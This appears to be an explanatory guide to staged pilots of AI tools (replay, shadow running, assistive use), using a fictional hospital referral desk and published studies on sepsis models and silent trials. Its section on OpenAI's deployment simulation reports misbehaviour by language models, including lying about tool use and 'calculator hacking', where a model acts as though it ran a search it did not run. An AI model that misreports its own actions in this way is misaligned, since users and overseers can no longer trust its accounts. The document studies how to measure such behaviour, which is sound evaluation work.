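# Staged pilots of AI systems: replay, shadow running, restricted assistance, and rollback that does not need the model

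## What a staged pilot is and what each stage can show

A staged pilot introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system into an organisation's work gradually. The organisation first runs the system on old cases, then on live cases with the results hidden from staff, and then as an aid to staff who still make the decisions. It moves to the next stage only if the evidence from the current one is good enough. Much of the writing on the practice is medical, but the method suits any office with a steady stream of similar cases, such as insurance claims or benefit applications.

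A pilot is bounded when the organisation sets limits in advance on the number of cases, the duration, what the system may do, and which people it may affect. Within these limits, the system runs in one of three modes. *Replay* means running it on recorded past cases, with only the information that staff had at the time. *Shadow running* means running it on live cases without using its output in the work. In *assistive mode*, the system may advise, draft or flag, and a person decides or carries out the action.

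*Rollback* means stopping the system and returning software, data and affected cases to an acceptable earlier state. *Fallback* is how the work continues while the model is off or unavailable. An organisation can have either without the other. An office might be able to switch a model off within a minute and restore last week's database, but have nobody left who knows how to do the work by hand. Or its staff might take over by hand without trouble, but have no list of the several hundred wrongly sorted cases that the model has already sent to other departments' queues.

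### A referral desk and four measures

In this fictional example, a hospital desk receives 1,000 referral letters a week from family doctors. A member of staff spends five minutes reading each letter and marks it urgent or routine. The reading takes about 83 hours a week, the work of a little over two full-time people. Two per cent of the referrals, 20 a week, are urgent, and an urgent referral in the routine queue may wait for weeks. The hospital is considering an AI tool that scores each letter for urgency and flags those above a threshold.

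*Sensitivity* is the share of truly urgent referrals that the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of routine referrals that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that in one week the tool flags 18 of 20 urgent referrals and leaves 882 of 980 routine ones unflagged, so both measures are 90%. It has then flagged 18 urgent referrals and 98 routine ones, and roughly five flags in six are false alarms. This happens because urgent cases are rare. Their rarity also makes overall accuracy useless here, because a tool that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time.

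Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. A tool that flags every letter has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent referral has a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 means that every urgent referral scores higher than every routine one. The desk's week contains 19,600 pairs of one urgent and one routine referral (20 times 980), and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the tool put 18,620 of them in the right order. The AUROC is useful for comparing tools, but it does not show how many urgent letters the desk would miss at the threshold it uses.

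All of these numbers come from samples, and a *confidence interval* shows roughly how far chance might have moved them. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For 18 urgent letters caught out of 20, the Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a range of about 70% to 97%. The range for specificity in the same week is narrower, 88% to 92%, because there were 980 routine letters. After ten weeks at the same rate, with 180 urgent letters caught out of 200, the range for sensitivity narrows to 85% to 93%. The desk will therefore know fairly soon how many false alarms to expect, but will take much longer to learn what it most needs to know, which is how many urgent patients the tool misses. The interval also accounts only for chance in sampling. If all ten weeks fall in summer and winter referrals are different, the range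 will be narrow but may still be wrong.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Suppose the tool's developer reports an AUROC of 0.95 on a large set of past referrals from other hospitals. That is a reason to look further at the tool, but whether it is safe at this desk depends on several things the developer's test did not include.

The inputs a model receives in use can differ from those it was developed on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how medical AI fares after its development, reports that a model's performance can change with the mix of patients, the way staff capture data, local information systems and standards of care. At the referral desk, the change might be something as ordinary as a batch of scanned faxes, or a new form that puts the patient's symptoms on the second page. Performance can drop sharply on new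 patients. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did poorly when outsiders tested it on other patients. Their own kidney-ultrasound model fell from an AUROC of 0.90 in testing to 0.50 on new patients.

Staff also react to the tool. El Arab and colleagues name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should correct it, and the burden of too many alerts. If staff come to trust the tool and read only the flagged letters, the desk can catch only the urgent letters the tool flags, and two urgent patients a week go into the routine queue without anyone reading their letters. If staff start ignoring flags because 98 a week are false alarms, the tool adds work and has no other effect. If they keep reading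 every letter as carefully as before, the desk is as safe as it was but saves no time. The tool's score is the same in all three cases, so one cannot work out from that score alone how well a person using the tool will perform.

The tool's output also has consequences, and some of them affect its later inputs. Once flags decide who gets an early appointment, family doctors may notice which phrases get a quick answer and start to use them, and a score learned from the old letters will fit the new ones less well. *AI as an intervention* (2025) concludes that developers should treat a medical AI tool as an intervention and judge it by how it changes what happens to patients. This matters more for agentic systems, which plan several steps and act through other software. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small error early in such a sequence can cascade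 into high-impact actions. If the referral tool could also book appointments and write to patients, one misread letter might lead to a wrong booking, a wrong message and a discharge from the waiting list before anyone checked.

### What each mode can reveal

Replay leaves out nearly all of these complications. Shadow running adds the live inputs, and assistive mode adds the staff and the consequences.

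| Mode | Where the inputs come from | Who sees the output | Can it affect a case? | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded past cases, with only what staff knew at the time | Evaluators | No, the decisions are already past | Gross errors, types of case with weak results, a plausible threshold | Whether today's inputs look the same, whether the live connection works, how staff respond |
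| Shadow running | Live cases as they arrive | Evaluators, but not the staff who handle the cases | No, provided the system cannot write to live records | Missing or late data, a changed mix of cases, disagreement with unaided staff | How staff respond to advice, whether the people concerned end up better off |
| Assistive mode | Live cases, which earlier advice may already have shaped | The staff who handle the cases | Yes, through a person's decision or action | Overrides, automation bias, time saved or added, knock-on effects | How the system would do with nobody checking, what the same staff would have decided without it, very rare harms |

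Nobody acts on the model's output in either replay or shadow running, but shadow running is useful for testing the data supply and the system's operation as much as for measuring accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, lists what a hospital should check in the shadow phase: whether the data are available, how much is missing, how long the model takes to answer, whether performance holds in subgroups, and how often the model is given a type of patient it does not support. A recorded data set usually hides most of these problems because somebody has already cleaned it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) notes that shadow data reflect the true case mix and working conditions of the place where the system will be used, which older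 data may not.

Shadow running has another use that is easy to overlook. While the output stays hidden, the staff's decisions remain their own, and evaluators can compare the tool with unaided human judgement on the same live letters. As soon as staff see the flags, that comparison is gone for those cases. A hospital that wants to know how many urgent referrals its own readers miss had better find out before it switches the flags on. (It will also need someone qualified to decide who was right when reader and tool disagree, since the reader's mark is not automatically the correct one.)

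Shadow running cannot show how staff react to a tool's predictions. The paper on heart drugs leaves usability, automation bias, overrides and unintended effects on the workflow to later studies in which clinicians see the predictions. A tool can therefore get excellent figures in a long shadow run and still make the desk's work worse in the first week staff use it. Good results in assistive mode come from the tool and the staff who check it, so they are weak evidence for letting the tool sort referrals alone.

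### Where the practice comes from

Offices did something similar long before they used machine learning. When a firm replaced clerks or an old machine with a computer, it could run the old and new processes on the same work for a time and compare the results, which was called *parallel running*. Crown Life, an insurance company, moved all its ordinary policy processing to a new computer system on 1 January 1962. According to Jasper Moore's account in the Society of Actuaries' *Electronic Data Processing* (1962), the company prepared for three years, ending with six months of parallel operation on a ten per cent sample. This was a bounded pilot in most respects, because it covered a fixed share of the cases while the old process still handled the actual work.

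IBM's user manual for its 1130 computer describes a *pilot* method, in which the new system takes over only part of the job, and contrasts it with switching everything over at once on a given date. The manual recommends choosing a part that is as self-contained as possible, working out the effects on other departments, and warning them well ahead. At the referral desk, this would favour starting with one clinic's letters, for example, rather than a random tenth of all letters.

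Time magazine reported that Pennsylvania put an early payroll computer to work too quickly. The machine issued wildly wrong cheques and left employees without pay just before Christmas. The state gave the payroll back to its clerks and called in experts to find the fault. It had not tested the computer adequately, but it could fall back on the clerks because they were still there and still knew the job.

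Parallel running only partly carries over to AI. A payroll has a right answer that anyone can check with arithmetic, so when the old and new systems differ, one of them is nearly always wrong. But two competent nurses may disagree about whether a referral is urgent, so the hospital needs to investigate mismatches between the tool and the person reading the referral. It learns little from counting them alone.

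Air traffic control has a version of shadow running called the shadow-mode trial. A new tool receives live radar and flight data while controllers keep separating aircraft with the existing equipment, and the trial team studies what the tool would have advised. This method suits air traffic control because nobody can stop the traffic to run a test.

In medicine, shadow running is usually called a *silent trial*. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as integrating an AI system into the intended operational systems without affecting patient care, and give silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as synonyms. They think too few hospitals use the method, and for too few purposes, and would extend it to uses such as local fairness checks and engaging patients. The evidence about later stages is also thin. El Arab and colleagues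 searched four large databases up to February 2026 and included only eighteen studies or reports on medical AI after development. These were a mix of live monitoring, shadow studies and work on governance.

### The order of the stages

The order of replay, then shadow running, then assistance is a convention, but there are good reasons for it. Replay is cheap and fast. The hospital can put a year of old referrals through the tool in days, without exposing any patient to its mistakes. Shadow running can go only as fast as new letters arrive, and it needs a working connection to live systems. Assistance exposes patients to the tool's errors. It makes sense to use the cheap, harmless test to rule out bad tools before paying for the others. *AI as an intervention* makes a similar argument, that developers should get the most from existing data because prospective trials are expensive.

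Nobody has shown that one sequence is best, and published schemes divide the process differently. Kwong and colleagues use three phases: model development, a silent trial, and clinical evaluation. The paper on heart drugs has six, ending with a randomised trial and surveillance after deployment. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) modelled their phases on those of drug trials but noted where the analogy fails.

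Many products seem to reach the market without going through the later stages. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and found an evaluation of clinical effectiveness for three devices. A search of registries and journals will miss trials that hospitals ran for their own use and did not register or publish, so the real share is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to be reassuring. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found that the evidence for products that read images of the eye varied widely. LumineticsCore had a randomised trial, SELENA+ had a prospective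 silent study, and OphtAI's published evidence was all retrospective.

Other organisations go through a stage more than once. Kwong and colleagues ran their silent trial twice and repaired the model's inputs in between. Tools built on large language models may need to repeat stages more often. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that a new model version from the supplier, a reworded prompt or an updated set of reference documents can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code. If the referral desk's supplier replaces the underlying model in the sixth week of shadow running, the results from the first five weeks are for the old version of the tool.

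## Replaying historical cases

Replay is the easiest stage to repeat when a supplier changes the model, because the cases are already on file. It is also the stage where mistakes most easily make the tool look better than it is. Most of the work is reconstructing what staff knew when they made each decision and finding out what the right decision would have been.

### The procedure

Evaluators first choose which cases to replay. A random sample of recent letters reflects the desk's real mix of urgent and routine letters, but 1,000 letters will contain only about 20 urgent ones, so the hospital may prefer to take 500 of each. Sensitivity and specificity should stay about the same in such a sample, because each is measured within one group, but the share of flags that are correct changes a great deal. A tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 450 urgent letters and 50 routine ones,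 so nine flags in ten would be correct. In an ordinary week at the desk, about five flags in six would be false alarms. The evaluators have to weight their results back to the real mix before estimating how many false alarms to expect.

They then cut off each record at the moment of decision, here when a staff member opened the letter. The tool may use only the letter and whatever the patient's file contained that morning. This is hard to reconstruct because many databases overwrite old values, so a patient's list of diagnoses shows what doctors know today, not what they knew last March. If the database keeps no history of a field, it is usually safer to leave the field out, even though the tool might do a little better with it.

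Before the run, the evaluators fix the model version, its instructions and the threshold. If they use the replay to choose the threshold, they should choose it on one half of the letters and measure the result on the other half, because a threshold picked to suit particular letters will perform better on those than on new ones.

Scoring requires deciding what counts as one case. The referral tool scores each letter once, but some tools score the same person repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The higher figure describes how well the tool picks out the right patients at some point in their stay,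 while the lower one is a better guide to how far a nurse can trust the current score.

The last step is to read the errors, which may well be the most useful part of the exercise. If the tool catches 450 of 500 urgent letters, a clinician can read the 50 it missed in a little over four hours. Suppose 30 of the 50 come from one clinic whose doctors describe symptoms in an unusual shorthand. The hospital could not have learned this from the overall score, and it can now leave that clinic out of the pilot. Some of the apparent misses will also turn out to be mistakes in the hospital's own records.

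### Leakage

Leakage means that a test case contains information nobody had when the real decision was made. At the referral desk, this could be a reader's pencilled "urgent" on the scanned letter, or a clinic code that staff enter only after sorting. A tool that relied on the pencil mark would score almost perfectly in replay but do much worse in live use, because incoming letters don't have the mark yet.

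The Epic Sepsis Model had a less obvious version of the problem. It calculates a new score for hospital patients every 20 minutes from their electronic records, and hospitals want it to warn them about sepsis before a doctor notices. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined its scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. They then calculated the model's performance three times, each time counting scores only up to an earlier point in the stay.

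| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment, whichever came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. So stopping the record at the formal onset of sepsis would seem correct but would still let evidence of the doctors' suspicions into the test. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, study co-author Jenna Wiens similarly said that some of the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Once the evaluators removed that information, the model did no better than chance.

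But leakage does not explain the whole drop, because prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when there are fewer data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cutoff from the formal criteria to the first sign of treatment. Epic's model fell by 0.15 and the simple one by 0.09, so more than half of the drop might have happened without any leaked suspicion. The practical conclusion is much the same either way, because a hospital that buys an early-warning model needs it to work early.

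Epic's spokesperson told Becker's that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and published positive effects on patients. Those studies may be sound, but they concern what happened when staff used the model, so they do not make the 0.87 a valid measure of early warning.

Later work suggests that developers can remove much of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's second version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. They say the first version probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as an input. According to Epic, more than 100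 organisations were still using that version in August 2025. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged by the new version did not have sepsis.

Evaluators can also disagree about when the decision occurs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3, a standard definition. A model that warns three hours before that onset would look early in replay, but its warning would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment. The result also depends on which clinical action the replay stops before. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping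 before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3, but stopping before the first lactic acid test reduced it to 0.75.

For the referral desk, a sensible precaution is to list every input with its entry time and remove any entered after the letter was opened. The evaluators can also remove suspicious fields one at a time and rerun the test. If the score drops sharply without the clinic code, they should find out when staff enter that code. They should also investigate any unexpectedly excellent result in the same way.

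### Cases whose outcome nobody knows

Even if the records are clean, the evaluators still need to know which patients were urgent, and past decisions may have affected whether anyone found out. If the desk gave a patient an early appointment, a specialist examined them and recorded the findings. If the desk marked the letter routine, the patient may have waited for months, gone elsewhere, recovered or died, and the hospital may not know whether the case was urgent when the letter arrived. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

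The standard example is bail, where a court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether they would have appeared. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where agencies learn some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they chose to investigate. *AI as an intervention* describes a model that looks for structural heart disease in a cheap and common heart tracing. Only patients who also had an expensive ultrasound scan have a confirmed diagnosis, so the test leaves out people whom no doctor thought to scan, even though the tool would be most useful for finding disease in them. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*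 that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new tool is meant to improve.

One remedy is to give more weight to the known cases that resemble the unknown ones. If staff examined one in ten letters of a certain type, each examined letter counts as ten. This is called *inverse-propensity weighting*, where the propensity is the probability that the hospital learned the outcome.

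Suppose that over ten weeks the desk received 10,000 letters and gave early appointments to 1,700 patients. The evaluators divide the letters by whether they name a warning symptom.

| Type of letter | Letters | Examined early | Found urgent | Urgent and flagged by the tool | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a warning symptom | 1,000 | 800 | 96 | 90 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 |
| Names none | 9,000 | 900 | 8 | 4 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |

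Among the patients whom specialists examined, the tool flagged 94 of 104 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 90%. The weighted estimate uses this formula:

*Estimated sensitivity = sum of (Z × Y × F ÷ p) ÷ sum of (Z × Y ÷ p)*

For each letter, Z is 1 if a specialist examined the patient early, Y is 1 if the case was urgent, and F is 1 if the tool flagged it. Each is 0 otherwise. The probability of an early examination for that type of letter is p. The numerator is 90 × 1.25 + 4 × 10 = 152.5, and the denominator is 96 × 1.25 + 8 × 10 = 200. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 76%, so the tool misses about one urgent patient in four, rather than the one in ten implied by the simple figure. The simple figure was too high because it came mostly from letters with an obvious warning symptom, which are easy for both the tool and the staff.

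The corrected estimate depends heavily on the eight urgent patients in the second row. If the tool had flagged five of them instead of four, the estimate would have risen from 76% to 81%. This sensitivity grows quickly as propensities get smaller. If staff had examined only 1% of the letters without a warning symptom, each urgent patient found among them would count as a hundred. If they had examined none, p would be zero and the formula could not be used, because no calculation can recover the outcomes of a type of case that past staff always handled in the same way.

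The calculation can also fail if patients got early appointments for unrecorded reasons. It assumes that, among letters of the same type, chance largely determined which patients were seen early. This might be true if some weeks had spare clinic slots. But family doctors may have telephoned about the patients who worried them most, and nobody recorded the calls. The 900 examined patients would then be sicker than the other 8,100, and the estimate of 80 urgent cases in this group would be too high. The evaluators could not detect this from the records.

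*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a single estimate only if outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts and every type of case has a real chance of being examined. If the decision-maker also acted on facts outside the record, the paper offers only *partial identification*, a range of values that the data cannot rule out. The referral desk can work out a rough range by assuming only that unexamined patients were urgent no more often than examined patients with the same type of letter. There could then be anywhere from zero to 96 further urgent cases, and the tool might have flagged all of them or none, so its sensitivity lies somewhere between 47% and 95%. The old records cannot narrow this range, and a manager who sees how wide it is may be more willing to pay for better data.

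De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records contain every relevant fact. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps. If every reader at the desk has always marked a certain kind of letter routine, the evaluators might accept "routine" as the correct answer. This is reasonable for a request to renew a prescription, but it also builds into the test any mistake the readers all share.

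The decision can change the outcome as well as hide it. *Ground(less) Truth* calls such changes *intervention effects*. If the hospital defines an urgent case as one in which the patient got worse within a month, then a patient who recovered because the desk sent them straight to a specialist will count as a false alarm, and the tool will be marked down for agreeing with a good decision. It is better to define urgency by what the specialist found at the first examination.

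Where it can, the hospital should obtain the missing answers. It can draw a few hundred letters at random from those that staff marked routine, and ask specialists to reread them and follow up the patients. Because the selection is random, the evaluators know each letter's exact probability of being selected, and unrecorded reasons cannot bias the choice. This costs money, and some patients will be impossible to trace, but it is more useful than a sophisticated correction to a bad sample.

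### Outcomes the model may have seen in training

Another difficulty with large language models is that their training data may include the answer to a test case. This problem comes up all the time when people test the models as forecasters. Past questions are convenient because the answers are already known, but a model that correctly names the winner of an old election may be remembering the result. The usual remedy is to use only questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ends.

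Private referral letters are unlikely to be on the public internet, but court judgments, planning decisions, reports of company failures and published medical case reports often are. An office that replays such public cases should assume that the model's training data covers some of them. Private records can also get into a model if a supplier has adapted its product using the customer's files. The hospital should ask the supplier which letters it has used, and keep some letters that the supplier has never received.

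Using only cases that postdate the training data limits the sample at both ends, because the most recent cases may not have outcomes yet. Suppose the training data end in January 2026 and the hospital runs its replay at the end of June. It has about 21,000 letters from those five months, including some 420 urgent cases. But patients from May and June may not have seen a specialist yet, so the hospital has outcomes mainly for the first three months. A busy desk will still have enough cases, but an office that handles 30 complicated claims a year may have almost none left to test on and would do better to move to shadow running early.

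The evaluators can also compare the tool's results on cases from before and after the training date. A sharp drop in performance on the later cases suggests that the tool had memorized earlier outcomes, although a change in the mix of cases could also cause one. They must also switch off web search during the replay, or restrict it to pages as they existed at the time of each case. Otherwise the model can look up outcomes that were not in its training data.

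### When an agent departs from the record

When an agent acts in a replayed case, the rest of the record no longer shows what would have happened next, a problem that does not arise with a tool that only scores letters. Suppose the referral tool can also write to family doctors. Given an old letter that a reader marked routine, it asks the doctor for a missing blood result. The file contains no reply, because nobody asked at the time. It does contain a second letter from April, in which the doctor complains about the wait, but the doctor wrote that letter after the hospital had done nothing. The evaluators therefore cannot give it to the agent as the next event.

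The longer the task, the more likely an agent is to depart from the historical record. If an agent has a 90% chance of matching what staff did at each step, and the steps are independent, 59% of its runs will still match the record after five steps and 35% after ten. Scoring only the runs that match would be a mistake, because it would leave out every run in which the agent acted differently from the staff, for better or worse.

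Evaluators can stop at the first departure and ask a qualified person whether the agent's step was sensible. To find out what would have followed, they have to simulate it. In medicine, some researchers build a computer model of the whole path that patients take through a hospital and put the decision tool inside it. For the referral desk, the model might begin as a simple queue. The tool flags 116 letters a week, so if every flagged patient is to get an early appointment and the clinic has 80 a week, the queue grows by 36 patients a week. After ten weeks, 360 people are waiting, and an urgent patient who joins the end of the queue waits four and a half weeks. The hospital would learn from this that it needs a higher threshold or a bigger clinic, which it could not learn from the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

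*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review based on a search in May 2023, found 886 studies that developed or evaluated tools for clinical decisions, and fewer than 3% of them simulated the path of care. Of the 21 simulation studies it examined, 19 measured outcomes for patients, and none measured effects on staff, such as burnout. Five modeled assumptions about staff or their capacity, such as the probability that a doctor sees an alert and follows it. Developers can use such a simulation to work out what happens if doctors follow 60% of alerts, but they have to get the 60% figure from another source.

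### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published replay of a general-purpose AI system comes from OpenAI, which in June 2026 described a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI wants to know how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

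The team takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and the previous model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model then labels the replies for 20 known kinds, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of a tool. The rate of each kind becomes the forecast for the new model after release, though the labelling adds some error. After the release, the team repeats the measurement on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast. Because each simulated conversation ends after one reply, the team does not have to simulate how the user would respond to the new model. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

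The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The team removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

Its main result is that the simulation usually predicted correctly whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to the next. Among kinds whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a collection of prompts that had provoked bad replies in the past, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). With so few cases, the Wilson confidence intervals overlap, at 67% to 99% for the simulation and 29% to 77% for the existing test. Three of the existing test's six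 failures were also ties. All three concerned extremist content, which the test had not found from either model, so it predicted no change. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The team's main preregistered test was harder, and the method did not pass it. The simulation had to forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than a naive guess that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the naive guess's (p = 0.66, so no evidence of a gain). Many rates had hardly changed, and the naive guess is difficult to beat in those cases. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer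 in eight. This is somewhat reassuring because developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before the release which categories those will be.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account, a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of 21. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The naive guess of 11.0 was much closer.

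To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. Because the model and the conversations now both matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. These caused most of the largest errors. The team calculates that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It suspects that the mismatch arose because the software that generated the replies differed from the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this. Changes in what users ask since the old conversations took place mattered less.

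Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A programming agent may make hundreds of calls to files and network services that have changed since the original run, and running an unreleased model on the live services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI employees had used. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

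That is a big improvement, but a realistic response can still be wrong. A simulated booking system might confirm an appointment that the real one would have refused. The judge was also a language model, built on GPT-5.4 like the simulator, and might have the same weaknesses. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path, which is when evaluators most need the simulator.

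Replay is poorly suited to finding rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The team's only example of a new kind of misbehaviour that the method can find is calculator hacking, which was relatively common. Their audit would have discovered it before GPT-5.1's release.

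OpenAI developed this method and tested it on its own models, using private conversations that outsiders cannot examine. The results are easier to believe because the team registered its forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4, reported that the main test failed, and corrected two errors in the analysis even though both corrections made the method look worse. However, the team revised the forecasts after the release, though before looking at the outcomes, so the registration was less strict than the company's shorter account implies. Outsiders can attempt a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's own comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

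### What a smaller organisation can copy

An office with a few thousand records cannot estimate rates of one in 100,000, but it can still use most of the method. The referral desk could take a random sample of 3,000 recent letters, including about 60 urgent ones, and keep a separate set of difficult letters for stress tests. The two sets should not be mixed, because only the random one represents an ordinary week. Recent letters are probably best, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. They later thought they should have used newer conversations.

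The hospital should also write down its forecast before the next stage, such as "We expect 98 false alarms and two missed urgent letters a week", so that it can check the forecast during shadow running. It should compare the tool with a simple rule, such as flagging every letter that contains "urgent" or "suspected cancer". If the tool barely beats the rule, further stages may not be worth the trouble.

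Before testing the tool, the evaluators can run an equivalent of the check that exposed OpenAI's worst error. They give 200 of the reconstructed letters, without the original marks, back to the desk's own readers and see whether the readers sort them as they did the first time. This takes about 17 hours of reading. If the readers disagree with their earlier decisions much more often than they disagree with each other on new letters, the reconstruction has probably lost something they relied on, such as a second page or a note from a telephone call, and the tool would be missing it too.

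To test an agent on past cases, a small office can load a test copy of its booking system, have the agent propose its next step, and stop there for a member of staff to judge. It does not need a language model to imitate the software. If the next step is a question to a family doctor, the evaluators can prepare three responses by hand (a normal result, an alarming one, and silence) and try each in turn. This will show whether the agent leaves the patient waiting in the routine queue when no answer comes, but not how often doctors fail to answer.

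## Running in shadow beside human work

Even a successful replay of old records cannot show whether new letters will reach the tool in a readable form, or whether its answers will arrive before the desk needs them. To find out, the hospital has to connect the tool to its live systems and let it score every letter as it comes in, with the scores hidden from the staff.

### The path of one case

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care runs models in shadow to predict the results of blood tests. A run starts when an event occurs in the hospital's records, such as a doctor signing an order for a test. Other kinds of model can run at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes. The software requests the patient's current data from the live record system, converts them to the form the model expects, and runs the model. It saves the prediction in a separate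 database with the patient's identifier, the time and the input data. Once the true result exists, another program looks it up and attaches it to the prediction. In a shadow run, the software doesn't send the prediction to the doctor's screen, as it would in normal use.

The referral desk needs much the same record, plus the reader's own decision. The entry for one letter might show that it arrived at 9:02, that the tool flagged it at 9:04, that a reader marked it routine at 10:15, and that a specialist found an urgent problem 24 days later. The times show whether the flags come early enough to help. If the tool runs overnight and the desk sorts most letters on the morning they arrive, even accurate flags will come too late. If the tool misses a letter, evaluators can use the stored inputs to see exactly what it received and find out why.

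Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models silently for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live orders than on old data, by about 0.05 on average. The model for abnormal sodium fell from 0.79 to 0.71, while the one for calcium fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, which could easily be chance. A drop in all 12 models is harder to explain by chance, even though many of them shared the same patients.

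The drop has several possible causes. The patients or the hospital's practices may have changed since the old data was collected. The team had also trained the models on data from a research warehouse, several processing steps away from the live records, and some items that seemed available in the warehouse data may not have been available when a doctor placed an order. The models did better when more of their inputs were present. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy a model on its results in the silent trial. Computing for their trial cost less than $300, not counting the engineers who connected it to the hospital's records.

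### Making sure the system cannot act

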